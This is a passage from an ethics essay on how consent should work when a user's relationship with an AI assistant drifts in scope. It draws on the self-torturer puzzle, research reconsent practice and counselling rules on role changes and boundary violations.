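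If he always does, he will reach the last setting after 1,000 weeks, or a little over 19 years, with $10 million. By then he will be in so much pain that he would gladly give all the money back to return to 0. He prefers setting 1 to 0, setting 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. Each preference seems reasonable, but together they form a cycle.

One reply is that some of the steps must have been mistakes. If 1,000 steps do more than $10 million worth of harm, the average step does more than $10,000 worth, whether or not the man can feel it. *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (Tenenbaum and Raffman, 2012) discusses a more elaborate version of this reply, in which the man describes his pain many times at each setting. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next 4% of the time, which would be evidence that the second hurts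 slightly more. At some point the extra pain would no longer be worth the money.

Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that this solves the problem, because the same puzzle arises without any gradual build-up. If every cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer, a smoker may think each one is worth the risk and also think that no amount of smoking is worth an early death. Since every choice is the same as the last, no particular cigarette marks the point where smoking stops being worth the risk.

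Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution concerns what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. You have to write often enough to finish, but no single afternoon of writing is necessary. Reading one more newspaper article on a Sunday therefore never stops you from finishing the book, but if you always read one more, you will never finish. They conclude that a pattern of choices can be irrational even if no individual choice in it is. The self-torturer's vague project is a life relatively free of pain. He has to stop somewhere, and he may reasonably stop at many different settings, but he doesn't have to stop at any particular one.

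Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that Tenenbaum and Raffman's reasoning fails for most vague projects and for the self-torturer too. If such cases are only versions of the ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap, they give no reason to rewrite the theory of rational choice. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, finds Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution incomplete and proposes that the self-torturer should be guided by a plan that it would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, even if he never adopted one.

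Whichever side of this dispute is right about drift, the man's acceptance of each step does not show that he accepts the total. On Tenenbaum and Raffman's account, each step could be reasonable even if the total is a disaster. If some steps were instead mistakes, he could not feel which ones.

### Where the comparison with drift holds

Dana could likewise have had good reasons for every conversation and, in January, good reasons to turn down the whole series. *Self-Torturers without Diminishing Marginal Value* (2016) describes a variant of the puzzle that is closer to her situation. Each turn of the dial brings a short burst of euphoria instead of money, and adds slightly to a chronic pain that lasts for life. Confiding in the assistant could be a similar trade if each evening's relief makes her a little more dependent on the assistant.

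Dana's case differs from the self-torturer's in important ways. He knows that the same offer will come every week and how the series ends, whereas Dana didn't know that she was in a series. She can also delete the memory, withdraw access to her email or stop, while he can never turn the dial back. Quinn stipulates that the last setting is terrible, but nobody has shown that confiding in an assistant ends terribly, and small steps can lead somewhere good, as they do in most friendships. Finally, the man's preferences are fixed in the puzzle, and Dana's may have changed.

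The puzzle is also about whether choices are rational, and permissions add up differently from preferences. Suppose you let a neighbour photograph your front door once a day for a year. You can't complain that there are 365 photographs, because you permitted them all. But together they show when you are usually out, and you could complain if the neighbour used them to work that out. Companies can combine facts in the same way. Pistilli and Trevelin describe how the US retailer Target identified pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented products, vitamins and cotton balls. No single purchase revealed the pregnancy, and customers could not easily have guessed that the combination would.

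Agreeing to every step therefore means agreeing to their sum, but not to a new use or power that the steps make possible. Dana chose to have each night's conversation, so she has no complaint about how many there were. But she did not, by doing so, agree to let software holding months of her confidences write to people who might hire her.

### Attachment and the lack of other help

Dana might have kept using the assistant because she was attached to it or because, like several of Vecchione and colleagues' participants, she had no better alternative. Agreement under those conditions may not be voluntary.

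Having few options doesn't usually invalidate consent. A patient can consent to the only treatment that could save her life, even though she has no acceptable alternative. Jacobs gives a commercial example from Australia, where two supermarkets control about 70% of the food market. A supplier who cuts prices because a supermarket threatens to drop the contract may not be acting wholly voluntarily, but the agreement still stands. Faden and Beauchamp's condition concerns control by other people, and the assistant does not set the price of therapy. If hardship alone invalidated consent, people who could not afford a therapist could not validly agree to use a cheaper assistant either, which would do little to help them.

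This reply is weaker if the provider caused the attachment. *Consent in Clinical Research* describes newer accounts that "moralize" some of the conditions of consent, so that pressure invalidates an agreement only if the party seeking it has done something wrong. Dana's loneliness would then not matter, but it would matter if the company had tuned the assistant to keep her talking. Ordinary friendliness would not be enough to invalidate her consent, since people validly agree to things with friends all the time. The company's conduct would have to be closer to manipulation, and it is hard to say where friendliness in a commercial product becomes manipulation.

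### Preferences that change along the way

If Dana says in May that she is glad to have a confidant, the conversations may have shaped that preference, as Shi and colleagues' experiments suggest.

Jacobs discusses this problem using L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, one that a person cannot imagine beforehand and that changes what they care about. Paul's examples include having a first child and becoming a vampire. Even if no vampire had ever regretted the change, that would not be very reassuring to someone considering it, because vampires judge it by the values they have as vampires. Jacobs argues that therapy using psychedelic drugs can be transformative, so patients cannot know in advance whether it is right for them.

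That doesn't necessarily make consent invalid. Jacobs separates two purposes of informed consent, protecting people from acts they have not authorised and helping them make choices that fit their values. Better preparation might achieve the first for these patients, but not the second. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* reports another view, that consent can be valid if people know how poorly they understand what is coming and decide to go ahead anyway. Miller and Wertheimer (2011), in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, reject the idea that valid consent must be an autonomous authorisation and ask instead whether the transaction was fair.

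These replies work best when there is a decision to prepare for. A doctor can warn a patient beforehand that a drug may change how they see things. Nobody could have timed such a warning for Dana, because no single conversation changed her. If the company asks her in May and she agrees, her agreement can cover what happens from then on, but it does not show that she would have accepted the change in January. Her January views have no special authority over her later ones, though, because people are free to change their minds, including about whom they like talking to.

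### The case against asking

Many people will think this makes too much of a few conversations. Colleagues become friends, and friends become confidants, without anyone agreeing on terms. Someone who interrupted a friend to ask whether their friendship now included talking about divorce would seem cold, and the question might damage the friendship it was meant to protect.

John Stuart Mill, quoted in the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, wrote, "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign". Consent protects that sovereignty by preventing others from doing things to a person against their will. Talking about a layoff is something Dana does herself. If the assistant demanded her agreement before letting her continue, it would be supervising her and treating her as less able to run her own life because she was sad. It would also have to monitor her moods and habits to know when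 to ask, and she might mind that more than the change itself.

Medical standards of consent may not apply here. Jacobs warns against carrying norms from one setting into another, and notes that consent standards are stricter in medicine because patients give up important rights to people who know far more than they do. Faden and Beauchamp confine the term "informed consent" to medicine and research.

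I think this view is right about the subjects Dana raises, the role she gives the assistant and how much she relies on it. These are hers to decide, and requiring her to approve each change would be paternalistic. The view is less persuasive about what the software stores and what it does in her name. Even friends who never discuss the terms of their friendship ask before borrowing the car. And unlike most friends, an assistant may keep a searchable record of everything she says, and the company behind it can change its personality. Earp and colleagues argue that such differences affect how far the norms of human relationships apply to AI.

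### Which changes need explicit agreement

Some changes of scope would let the assistant or its provider do things that would wrong the user if done without permission. Such a change needs the user's explicit agreement unless an earlier permission covers it, as both sides could fairly have understood that permission when it was given. If what the change allows is minor and easy to undo, the user's silence can be enough, but only if the provider has asked plainly, allowed time to object and made objecting easy.

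Some changes that need no agreement are still worth mentioning. *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent* points out that many people want to know they are in a medical study even when researchers do not need their consent, and that telling them is a way of respecting them. Similarly, a user might want to know that an assistant can't check on her tomorrow, but not want to be asked for her consent to keep talking to it.

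| Change in Dana's case | Would it wrong her without permission? | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| She starts talking about the layoff | No | Nothing |
| She treats the assistant as a confidant | No | Honesty about what it is and can do |
| She comes to depend on it | No | Perhaps information, but there is nothing to permit |
| Its memory keeps her confidences | Yes, if she switched memory on only for job applications | A plain question, with an easy way to delete them |
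| It reads and sends her email | Yes | Explicit agreement, after telling her what else it holds |
| It uses her confidences in messages to recruiters | Yes | Separate explicit agreement |

The second row is the least secure because it depends on the assumption that Dana herself made the assistant her confidant. If the company had deliberately trained it to draw out her troubles so that she would use it more, the company would be partly responsible for the change of role and could no longer defend itself by saying that she had chosen every conversation.

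## Ongoing consent in medicine and research

By June, Dana's assistant could do things that nobody had described to her in January. Medical researchers face a similar problem when a study runs for years. They have developed rules about when to go back to participants, and have tested which ways of asking for consent help them understand what they agreed to.

### Why one signature is too little

The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, originally expected researchers to obtain informed consent before a study began. That works for a six-week trial of one drug, but not for a biobank, which stores tissue samples and health data for many researchers to use. When a donor joins, nobody has thought of most of the studies that will use her sample. Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic consent*, point out that she is not agreeing to a single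 procedure with a fixed length and end point. Her main risk may be loss of privacy, not physical injury, and it grows as researchers become able to link more datasets.

Long treatments raise the same problem. Someone who starts a drug at 40 may still be taking it at 60, when she has other illnesses and doctors know more about its side effects. Her original agreement is then a poor guide to what she wants. But unlike a biobank donor, who might hear nothing for ten years, she probably sees a doctor from time to time, and either of them can reopen the question.

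People also often misunderstand what they signed. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* (Colombo, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2021) summarises a 2015 review by Tam and colleagues, which pooled data from 135 groups of research participants and found that understanding had not improved in 30 years. About 76% of participants understood that they could withdraw at any time, but only 55% could name at least one risk, and 52% understood randomisation, in which chance decides who gets which treatment.

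### Four models of consent

One-time consent covers a single study that the researcher describes beforehand, while broad consent covers unspecified future studies within stated limits. Some biobanks that rely on broad consent, such as UK Biobank, also send donors regular news.

The Common Rule, which governs most federally funded research on people in the United States, has allowed a form of broad consent since its 2018 revision. This consent covers only storing identifiable information and samples and using them in later research. Researchers cannot use it to get advance permission for whatever they might later want to do to a participant. An assistant's provider might similarly accept broad consent for keeping what a user has said, but not for acting in the user's name.

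In process consent, the researcher and participant revisit the participant's agreement throughout the study. Dynamic consent gives participants a website or app where they can see how researchers use their data and change what they allow. A biobank donor might permit all cancer research but ask to decide about each genetic study separately. She can also choose how often the biobank contacts her.

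| Model | What the person agrees to | When the question comes up again | Nearest equivalent with an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time | One study, described beforehand | Only if something important changes | Accepting the terms at sign-up |
| Broad | Future uses of a stated kind | Rarely | A setting that lets it "remember things you discuss" |
| Process | Taking part on this occasion | At every meeting, and during it | A check in the conversation itself |
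| Dynamic | The uses the person has selected | Whenever either side wants | A settings page with separate permissions |

Kaye and colleagues would also attach a donor's choices to her data in a form that computers can read, so any laboratory that received the sample would also receive the limits on its use. An assistant's memory could work similarly. If the notes about Dana's layoff had carried a tag restricting them to private conversation, the software could have kept them out of her messages to recruiters.

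*Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) extends dynamic consent to AI systems that model a particular person's mind or act as that person's proxy. It proposes separate permissions for collecting data, building the model, acting for the person and sharing data with others. One of the paper's imagined users, for example, could let her system draft messages but not send them. The researchers have not tested whether real users would understand or maintain so many permissions.

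### When researchers have to ask again

Where appropriate, the Common Rule requires researchers to promise participants that they will pass on "significant new findings" that "may relate to the subject's willingness to continue participation". The rule does not mention reconsent and sets no threshold for how significant a finding must be.

The fullest official advice on applying the provision is *New Information Provided to Previously Enrolled Research Subjects* (2020), by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary on protecting research participants. The advice is not binding. SACHRP distinguishes telling participants something new from asking them to review their consent. It uses "re-consent" to mean repeating the whole consent process with a complete new form. Researchers can often use a short addendum or a conversation instead, and SACHRP recommends the least burdensome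 method that suits the circumstances. It advises against making people initial every page of a revised form after each minor change.

SACHRP quotes firmer guidelines, published in 2016 by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences. These require researchers to renew consent if a study's conditions or procedures change substantively, or if new information could affect people's willingness to continue.

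*Communicating New Information to Currently Enrolled Research Subjects* (2026), a tip sheet from the US National Institutes of Health, lists new information that might change a participant's mind about staying in a study, including new risks, a smaller expected benefit, extra visits, a new alternative treatment and a change of lead investigator. According to the tip sheet, current participants don't need to be told about an increase in the total number of participants.

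How researchers should tell participants about a change depends on its size and on how the study can still affect them. If recruitment has closed but participants are still receiving a treatment, the researcher tells them about a minor change and makes a note. A significant change calls for a signed addendum, but if it is urgent, the researcher speaks to them first and gets the signature afterwards. Once the treatment is over, a conversation is normally enough even for a major change.

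A change in the participant can also require new consent. When children who joined a study with a parent's permission reach the legal age of consent, the US Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) advises investigators to obtain their own consent unless an ethics committee waives it. The study may be unchanged, but the parent no longer has the authority to give permission.

New uses of stored data are harder to handle because the researchers may have lost touch with the people the data came from. If a new study falls outside the original consent and contacting everyone is impractical, researchers often ask an ethics committee to represent the participants' interests.

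SACHRP accepts that a participant who keeps attending after receiving additional information may in some cases show continuing consent by doing so. The rule for children is stricter: according to NIH's *Research Involving Children*, a child must actively agree, and silence or a lack of objection is not enough. The difference makes sense because the adult has already given full consent and has just heard what is new. Nobody had told Dana anything new, so her continued use would not count as consent under SACHRP's reasoning.

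### Reading consent from behaviour

A participant can also lose the capacity that made her consent valid. In dementia this tends to happen gradually, and capacity can come and go during a study. Researchers surveyed in *Determining capacity of people with dementia to take part in research* found this difficult practically and ethically.

When a person with dementia cannot give informed consent, researchers usually ask a relative or another proxy. Dewing (2008), in *Process Consent and Research with Older Persons Living with Dementia*, objects that a proxy can decide whether the person takes part before the researcher has met them. People with dementia sometimes disagree with their proxies, and often object to a carer consenting for them. Many can still make choices and show what they want, even if they cannot retain information or weigh up consequences.

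Before seeking a person's consent, a researcher using Dewing's method gets permission from staff or relatives to approach them. This permission does not count as consent on the person's behalf. The researcher also learns how the person looks and behaves when at ease, then finds out what they can still decide. Someone with legal capacity may be able to go through an adapted version of ordinary informed consent.

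The researcher then explains the study in a way the person can follow. For a study of wandering that involved filming, Dewing showed people pictures of the video camera and let them handle the real one. The researcher checks for consent again on every occasion and throughout it, sometimes with an observer's help. Afterwards the researcher helps the person return to their usual surroundings and may raise any concerns with staff, with the person's agreement if possible.

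Throughout, the researcher has to keep asking how they know that this person is consenting, what the person understands about consenting, and how the person would show reluctance or objection. The last question is especially useful because a person who cannot say "I want to stop" might turn away or become restless instead, and a researcher who has not thought about what a refusal would look like could miss it.

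Dewing states that consent obtained this way is not informed consent if the person lacks capacity. If someone can barely communicate or cannot make even small choices, the researcher may have to leave them out of the study. Ethics committees in Britain and Ireland have accepted the method many times, but their approval does not show how often researchers interpret people's responses correctly.

Other researchers have used this approach to consent in difficult settings. In *Providing appropriate health and social care for people with dementia*, a study of prisons in England and Wales, interviewers followed the five steps with prisoners who might have dementia. They sought written consent from those who had capacity, and watched throughout the interview for signs that a prisoner had lost capacity or wanted to stop. In *Use of dementia care technologies to increase engagement*, a study on a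 specialist hospital ward, a health assistant asked patients for spoken assent and also judged it from their faces and body language. The researchers considered written consent too burdensome for these patients.

Dewing also considers people whose present wishes conflict with their earlier ones. A woman might once have said she would gladly take part in research, but now push the researcher's hand away. Dewing thinks it is wrong to value the past person above the present one, because that treats people with dementia as inferior to who they were. This fits the earlier conclusion that Dana's views in January have no special authority over her views in May.

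Of the medical practices described here, Dewing's method comes closest to inferring consent from conduct, so a provider might cite it to justify treating continued use as agreement. But the method is for people who cannot give informed consent, and Dana can answer a question. It also requires a researcher who knows the person and is looking for signs of unwillingness. A company that sees Dana return every night cannot tell from her visits whether she is content or lying awake and getting worse.

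Dewing advises approaching people when they are in a state of wellbeing, partly because positive emotions can help them think. Dana, however, confides mostly late at night, when she is upset, which is probably the worst time to ask her about permissions.

### What helps people understand what they agree to

Asking for consent again achieves little if people misunderstand the question. Researchers have compared ways of explaining a study by randomly assigning people to different versions and then testing their knowledge. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 39 such trials, which tested 54 changes to the usual procedure.

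| Change to the usual procedure | Number tested | Significantly improved understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Better consent forms | 22 | 9 |
| Video or computer presentations | 16 | 5 |
| Longer discussion | 6 | 3 |
| Test and feedback | 3 | 1 |
| Other | 7 | 2 |

In the trials that reported enough data for Nishimura and colleagues to pool, better consent forms seem to have improved understanding more than longer discussion did. Better forms raised understanding scores by 1.73 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary between people), which is a very large effect. For longer discussion, the abstract reports a gain of 0.53 and the results section 1.03, and the paper does not explain the difference.

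But most of the trials of consent forms asked people to imagine joining a study. The pooled effect on understanding was 2.23 standard deviations in imaginary studies and 0.57 in real ones, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Seven of the 22 changes to forms were tested in real studies, and only one of those seven significantly improved understanding. That change asked new mothers to opt out of a study instead of opting in, but did not simplify the text, and its trial involved just 44 people.

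Longer discussions worked in two of the four trials that tested them in real studies. In one, an oncology nurse made an extra telephone call to some of the 230 cancer patients. Those who got the call scored 83% on average, compared with 66% for those who did not. In another trial, an extra conversation with the enrolling doctor made no significant difference. Four trials are too few to show that discussion is generally better, but they are better evidence about real decisions than a large effect among people making hypothetical ones.

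Tests with feedback, which are used to make sure that people have understood, succeeded in only one of three comparisons. In that trial, older volunteers who got an answer wrong repeated the quiz up to three times, and scored 89% compared with 69%. The other two found gains of about ten percentage points, but their samples of 24 and 32 people with mental illness were too small for the gains to be statistically significant. In an earlier review by Flory and Emanuel (2004), all five test-and-feedback trials found significant improvement, but as Colombo and colleagues report, people may simply have memorised the answers.

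Asking people to explain a study in their own words should make this harder. Colombo and colleagues describe a 2013 review by Tamariz and colleagues of six studies with 1,620 participants. Comprehension was highest in the two studies that used this "teach-back" approach, or a variant that continues until the person gets it right. Spending time talking one-to-one was the most effective way to improve understanding.

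The best evidence on the length of consent forms comes from a more recent trial, *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026), which gave 334 US adults one of three forms for the same stroke-prevention study. The original had 21 pages. A 14-page version used tables and simpler words, and a three-page version followed a draft template from the US Food and Drug Administration. Readers of the 14-page form answered 79.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 65.7% for the original and 69.3% for the three-page form. The difference between the original and the three-page form was not statistically significant.

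These participants were also only imagining a decision, and a timer on each page encouraged them to read it. But about 95% said they felt well or very well informed, and this hardly varied between forms. An assistant that explains a new permission and then asks "Does that make sense?" would therefore learn almost nothing from a yes about whether the person understood.

Ongoing consent also depends on people remembering what they agreed to. Nishimura and colleagues argue that someone who remembers what a study is about can better decide whether to stay in it. Two of the videos they reviewed did not significantly improve immediate understanding but helped people remember more later. *Electronic informed consent*, a review of digital methods within trials, also describes better comprehension and recall, with audio and video particularly helping people who could not read. The studies it covers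 varied widely in design, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the technology.

### Whether repeated asking drives people away

Kaye and colleagues report that critics of dynamic consent expect it to make people consent "over and over again" to every development in a biobank, however trivial. These critics argue that some donors would much prefer to give a sample and hear no more about it. Others would tire of the requests and agree without thinking, which would make their consent less meaningful than a single careful decision.

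Kaye and colleagues reply that the platform can offer broad consent as one of its choices. A donor can agree to everything and ask for no updates, then change her mind five years later. Someone whose chronic illness gets worse can pause messages without withdrawing. Kaye and colleagues also expect fewer people to withdraw, because a donor who objects to one study could refuse it and stay in the rest. Many biobanks currently let donors only permit all approved research or leave altogether.

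This addresses the complaint about forcing people to engage, but it limits what dynamic consent can guarantee. A donor who selects "everything, no updates" and never logs in again has given ordinary broad consent. The platform helps people who use it, and Kaye and colleagues acknowledge that age, income and health affect who can get online. They suggest phone versions, help from relatives and continued face-to-face contact, all of which would take money or time.

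To settle the dispute, researchers would need to know how many participants ever change their settings, and how many respond when asked to consent again. Kaye and colleagues cite a survey in which 69% of 203 patients wanted to take part in biobank studies, but people can be keen to join a study and still ignore its messages for years. The 2021 paper on *'CTRL'*, an Australian platform for genomic research, suggested only that engaging participants may improve recruitment and retention. *Reflections on dynamic consent in biomedical research* (Teare, Prictor and Kaye, 2020) notes that several projects had tried dynamic consent over 12 years, so there has been time to collect figures on how many participants change their settings or respond.

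Much less is known about reconsent than about first consent. SACHRP found in 2020 that data were lacking on what happens when study organisers recommend reconsent for everyone enrolled, including whether ethics committees question it. It also found that little was known about how research sites obtain new consent when a committee requires it. Kaye and colleagues warn that reconsenting people is expensive and can lead to high drop-out, partly because participants are difficult to find. An assistant would not have trouble finding users, since it could ask them when they open the app, but they might still agree without reading.

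Research on initial consent is somewhat reassuring. Nishimura and colleagues found that efforts to improve understanding usually left recruitment unchanged or increased it. The exception was a trial that required doctors to tell cancer patients everything, in which patients understood more but recruitment fell. Colombo and colleagues summarise a 1998 review that also found that people given more information and time tended to be less likely to agree. These losses need not count against asking, because some of the people who declined may have understood the study properly and decided they didn't want to take part.

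### What carries over to assistants

Providers can borrow a practice from research ethics and name in advance the changes that will require them to ask for consent again. For an assistant, these could include becoming able to send messages as well as draft them, or using stored information for a new purpose. If a parent set up an account for a child, the child's eighteenth birthday could be another. NIH's examples of changes that matter to participants concern the study's risks, benefits, demands and staff. None concerns a participant who has become fond of the study nurse or relies on the weekly visits. By these standards, Dana's growing attachment would not require new consent either, which supports letting her decide what role the assistant plays and how much she relies on it.

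The principle of withdrawal without penalty also applies to AI assistants. Researchers in the United States must normally tell participants that they can stop at any time without losing benefits they are otherwise entitled to. Similarly, Dana would be able to delete what she said about the layoff while keeping her CV in memory, or withdraw access to her email and still chat. If she can only keep everything or delete everything, she is in the same position as the biobank donor who objects to one study. Withdrawal has limits in both cases. Dana cannot, for example, recall an email that has already reached a recruiter.

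Assistants may be better placed than most research teams to check understanding, because a conversation with a nurse is expensive, while an assistant can talk with every user at little extra cost. Before taking over Dana's inbox, it could ask her what she thinks it will be able to see and correct her if she leaves out the months of confidences. But the trials above tested people and paperwork, so they do not show that this would work with an assistant. The assistant's provider also wants Dana to grant the permission, so it has a reason to prefer a reassuring explanation.

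Other protections have no counterpart for AI assistants. A clinical study has a protocol, a written plan that fixes what the researchers will do, so everyone can tell when they propose something different. Nobody wrote down in January what Dana's assistant was for. If a rule required new consent when the scope changed, there would be nothing to compare her use in May with unless the product had recorded the original scope.

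In research, an ethics committee also decides whether a change matters. Researchers propose how to inform participants, and the committee can make the plan stricter or less burdensome for them. A company that runs an AI assistant usually decides for itself which of its changes are significant, and it may lose revenue if users refuse them. This is a reason for the company to commit publicly, before it knows which rules will be inconvenient, to rules about which changes require new consent.

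Research rules may also be too strict for some of what assistants do. Participants accept risks and inconvenience partly to benefit future patients, so researchers owe them a good deal of explanation. Dana uses the assistant for her own purposes, and it would be absurd to have her sign an addendum every time she found a new use for it. The comparison with research is strongest where the company gains something from her, such as information it can keep and reuse, or where a mistake could harm her before she notices it.

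Finally, in medicine, specific people are responsible for the conversation. If a cancer patient misunderstands the nurse who telephones, the nurse may hear it in the patient's voice, and the patient knows whom to call back. NIH treats a change in the only contact named on the consent form as something that might affect a participant's willingness to continue. Dana has no such contact. The company may be legally responsible for its product, but nobody there knows what she thought she was agreeing to when she connected her email.

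## Changes of role in counselling, and changes consent cannot permit

Dana's situation is closer to counselling than to a drug trial. A client confides in one counsellor for months, often while upset, and the counsellor's role can change along the way. Counsellors' written rules require the client's fresh consent for some changes of role and forbid a few others even if the client agrees.

### When a counsellor changes role

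The American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics* (2014) requires counsellors to obtain informed consent when they change their role from "the original or most recent contracted relationship" with a client. They must explain that the client may refuse services related to the change, and describe any consequences they foresee, whether financial, legal, personal or therapeutic. The code's examples include changing from evaluation to treatment, from counselling to mediation, and from individual to relationship counselling.

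Ruth, an invented client, has seen a counsellor alone for eight months about anxiety. She now talks mostly about her marriage, and the counsellor suggests that her husband, Tom, join them. Although the room and the subject would stay the same, Ruth would lose the one place where she could complain about Tom without his hearing it. The counsellor would have duties to Tom as well, after eight months of hearing only Ruth's side. Tom might ask what Ruth has said about him. The fee might change, and if the couple later divorced, one of them might want the counsellor's notes.

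The counsellor has to raise these matters with Ruth before the first joint session. When a counsellor takes on two people who know each other, the code also requires the counsellor to clarify at the outset which of them is a client and what the relationship with each will be. Tom has to give his own consent. If the counsellor's duties to the two of them later conflict, the counsellor must clarify or adjust the roles, or withdraw from one. Ruth can refuse the joint sessions, and the counsellor must tell her what refusing would mean. The code does not guarantee that her individual sessions would then continue, but her right to refuse would be worth little if she lost the counsellor by using it.

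This rule did not apply when Ruth moved from discussing her anxiety to discussing her marriage, because the counsellor was still her individual counsellor. The code therefore distinguishes a change of subject by the client from a change in the professional's role, much as the earlier argument about Dana did.

An assistant's role can change as Ruth's did, but in a single evening. Suppose Dana and her boyfriend have an argument, open the app on her phone and ask it who is right. He doesn't know that the assistant remembers months of her complaints about him. It has gone from being her confidant to mediating between them, and its answer may reveal something she told it in private. A counsellor would have to stop and explain this to both of them. An assistant could at least leave her private history out of the answer, or ask her beforehand whether to use it.

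The American Counseling Association may soon make its rule stricter. Under a draft revision of its *ACA Code of Ethics*, circulated for comment in 2026, counsellors would have to avoid changing roles except in exceptional circumstances, and document any change. Consent would still be necessary but no longer enough. *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics* (2026), from NBCC, a body that certifies counsellors, gave fall 2026 as the target for adopting a final version, which may differ from the draft.

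### Regular reviews

The 2014 code also calls for counsellors and clients to review the counselling plan regularly and revise it if it is no longer working. Some therapists also have clients fill in a short questionnaire at each session to see early if someone is getting worse. Therapists can also learn to notice when their relationship with a client is under strain, for example when the client goes quiet after a hurtful remark, and to talk about it openly.

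An assistant could easily ask the same questions, but a therapist acts on the answers. Researchers usually test progress questionnaires by comparing clients whose therapists see the answers with clients whose therapists do not. Any benefit they find therefore depends on what the therapist does after a bad answer, such as trying another approach or consulting a supervisor. If Dana's assistant asked her every month how she was doing, it would have no supervisor to consult, and it would carry on as before unless its provider had given it a way to respond to a bad answer. Evidence about repairing strained relationships is also hard to apply to assistants, because clients who are already improving may find it easier to forgive their therapist. A recovered relationship therefore does not show that talking about the strain helped.

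A review in counselling can also end the relationship. The American Counseling Association's draft tells counsellors to stop when a client no longer needs help, is unlikely to benefit or is being harmed. A company that earns money from Dana's use has little reason to build a review that might end in advice to stop.

### Boundary crossings and boundary violations

Many changes that worry counsellors are too small to count as a new role. A counsellor might accept a lift from a client, or mention their own divorce to a client. Therapists discuss such changes in terms of boundaries. *This Couldn't Happen to Me*, an article on sexual misconduct by therapists, defines a boundary as "the edge of appropriate professional behavior" and says where it lies depends most of all on context.

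In *The concept of boundaries in clinical practice*, the psychiatrists Gutheil and Gabbard (1993) examined boundaries in nine areas, including role, time, money, gifts, clothing and physical contact. They distinguished boundary crossings, which depart from usual practice without harming the patient, from boundary violations, which harm or exploit the patient. Helping up a patient who has fallen is a crossing. The same act can be either. A session that runs 20 minutes over might help a patient through a crisis, or be the start of special treatment that serves the therapist.

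Gutheil and Gabbard also described how small departures can lead to large ones, which looks a lot like drift. Therapists rarely go directly from talking to sex. Gutheil and Gabbard set out a common sequence in which therapist and patient start using first names, and personal conversation intrudes on the clinical work. They move on to pats on the shoulder, hugs, trips outside the office and sessions over lunch, then to dinner, films and finally intercourse.

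Psychiatric Times, a magazine for psychiatrists, reports that subtle breaks in the usual arrangements precede most of the worst violations, but this can be true even if most subtle breaks never lead to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 therapists sometimes hug clients, and that 10 of the 1,000 eventually have sex with a client. If 9 of those 10 were among the huggers, hugging preceded 90% of the misconduct, yet 291 of the 300 huggers, or 97%, never had sex with a client. In this example, therapists who hug clients are about 21 times as likely to offend as those who don't (3% against 0.14%), so a supervisor would have good reason to ask about the hugging, but not to assume misconduct.

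Gutheil and Gabbard acknowledged that not all boundary crossings, or even violations, lead to sexual misconduct. In a later paper, *Misuses and Misunderstandings of Boundary Theory in Clinical and Regulatory Settings*, they warned that regulators could harm patients by frightening therapists into rigidity, and described a cartoon in which a therapist sneers at a patient for offering to shake hands.

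Others go further. Kroll (2001) argues that expanding the boundary concept has been unnecessary and unhelpful. Ofer Zur, another critic, points out that a therapist in a small town cannot avoid meeting clients at the shop or the school. Zur argues that such overlapping relationships can protect people from exploitation by making them less isolated, but still considers sex with a current client always unethical.

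Knowing the sequence may not help people stop, either. Gabbard once hoped that teaching clinicians about early breaches would prevent serious ones, but was much less hopeful by the time of a 2016 interview with Psychiatric News, having seen serious violations continue despite this teaching. The teaching may have prevented some violations, but this suggests that people can know how early breaches lead to serious ones and still commit them. Vecchione and colleagues similarly found chatbot users who knew the risks and carried on.

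The invented numbers are also relevant to Shi and colleagues' proposal to notify users as soon as a chat turns emotional. Nearly everyone who comes to depend on an assistant must have had a first emotional exchange with it, but many people have such an exchange and never become dependent. Notifying all of them may therefore be too cautious.

### What a client cannot permit

The American Counseling Association prohibits sexual and romantic relationships between counsellors and current clients, whether online or in person. The ban continues for five years after the last professional contact. After that, the counsellor must still record in writing whether the relationship could be exploitative or harmful, and avoid it if so. The client's consent does not change these rules, nor does it allow a counsellor to become a current client's friend on social media or take a commission for referring a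 client to another professional.

The usual justification is that the client depends on the therapist and has less power. Psychiatric Times' *Patient-Therapist Boundary Issues* says that a difference in power always exists in psychoanalytic therapy, and that payment makes the relationship fiduciary, meaning the therapist has a duty to act in the patient's interest. This justification can support a ban in two ways.

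One argument against letting a client's consent permit a romantic or sexual relationship with her therapist is that the consent is unreliable. The therapist knows much more about her fears than she knows about the therapist's. She may worry that refusing would end the treatment, and therapy itself may have produced her feelings for the therapist. Some clients would surely still consent freely, but the therapist, who wants the answer to be yes, would be the one judging whether they had. Faden and Beauchamp judged consent rules by how rarely the rules count people as consenting when they have not truly authorised something. A rule that let therapists accept a client's consent here would do badly on that test.

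The other argument is that even valid consent would not make the change acceptable, because the therapist has a duty that the client's permission does not remove. Similarly, a judge may not take money from one side even if the other side agrees. This argument doesn't depend on clients being incapable of deciding. It also fits the way therapists assign blame. Another article in Psychiatric Times accepts that both people may contribute to a violation, but says that this does not exonerate the therapist.

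The objection is that such a ban denies adults a choice. People consent to relationships with employers, landlords and much richer partners, all of whom have power over them. Some therapists and clients might have been happy together, and a blanket rule overrides the client's decision, however carefully considered. The five-year limit is also hard to justify, because the client does not change on the day it expires.

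The objection is partly right, since the ban must sometimes prevent a relationship that would have harmed nobody. But it restricts clients little. It rules out only one potential partner, and it binds the therapist, who accepted the restriction when entering the profession. The objection would be much stronger if the ban took away something people could not get elsewhere.

### Which changes an assistant should not ask for

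A user's consent should not permit a change in an assistant's role if the relationship itself makes that consent unreliable, serious harm is likely enough, and the user would lose little by not having the option.

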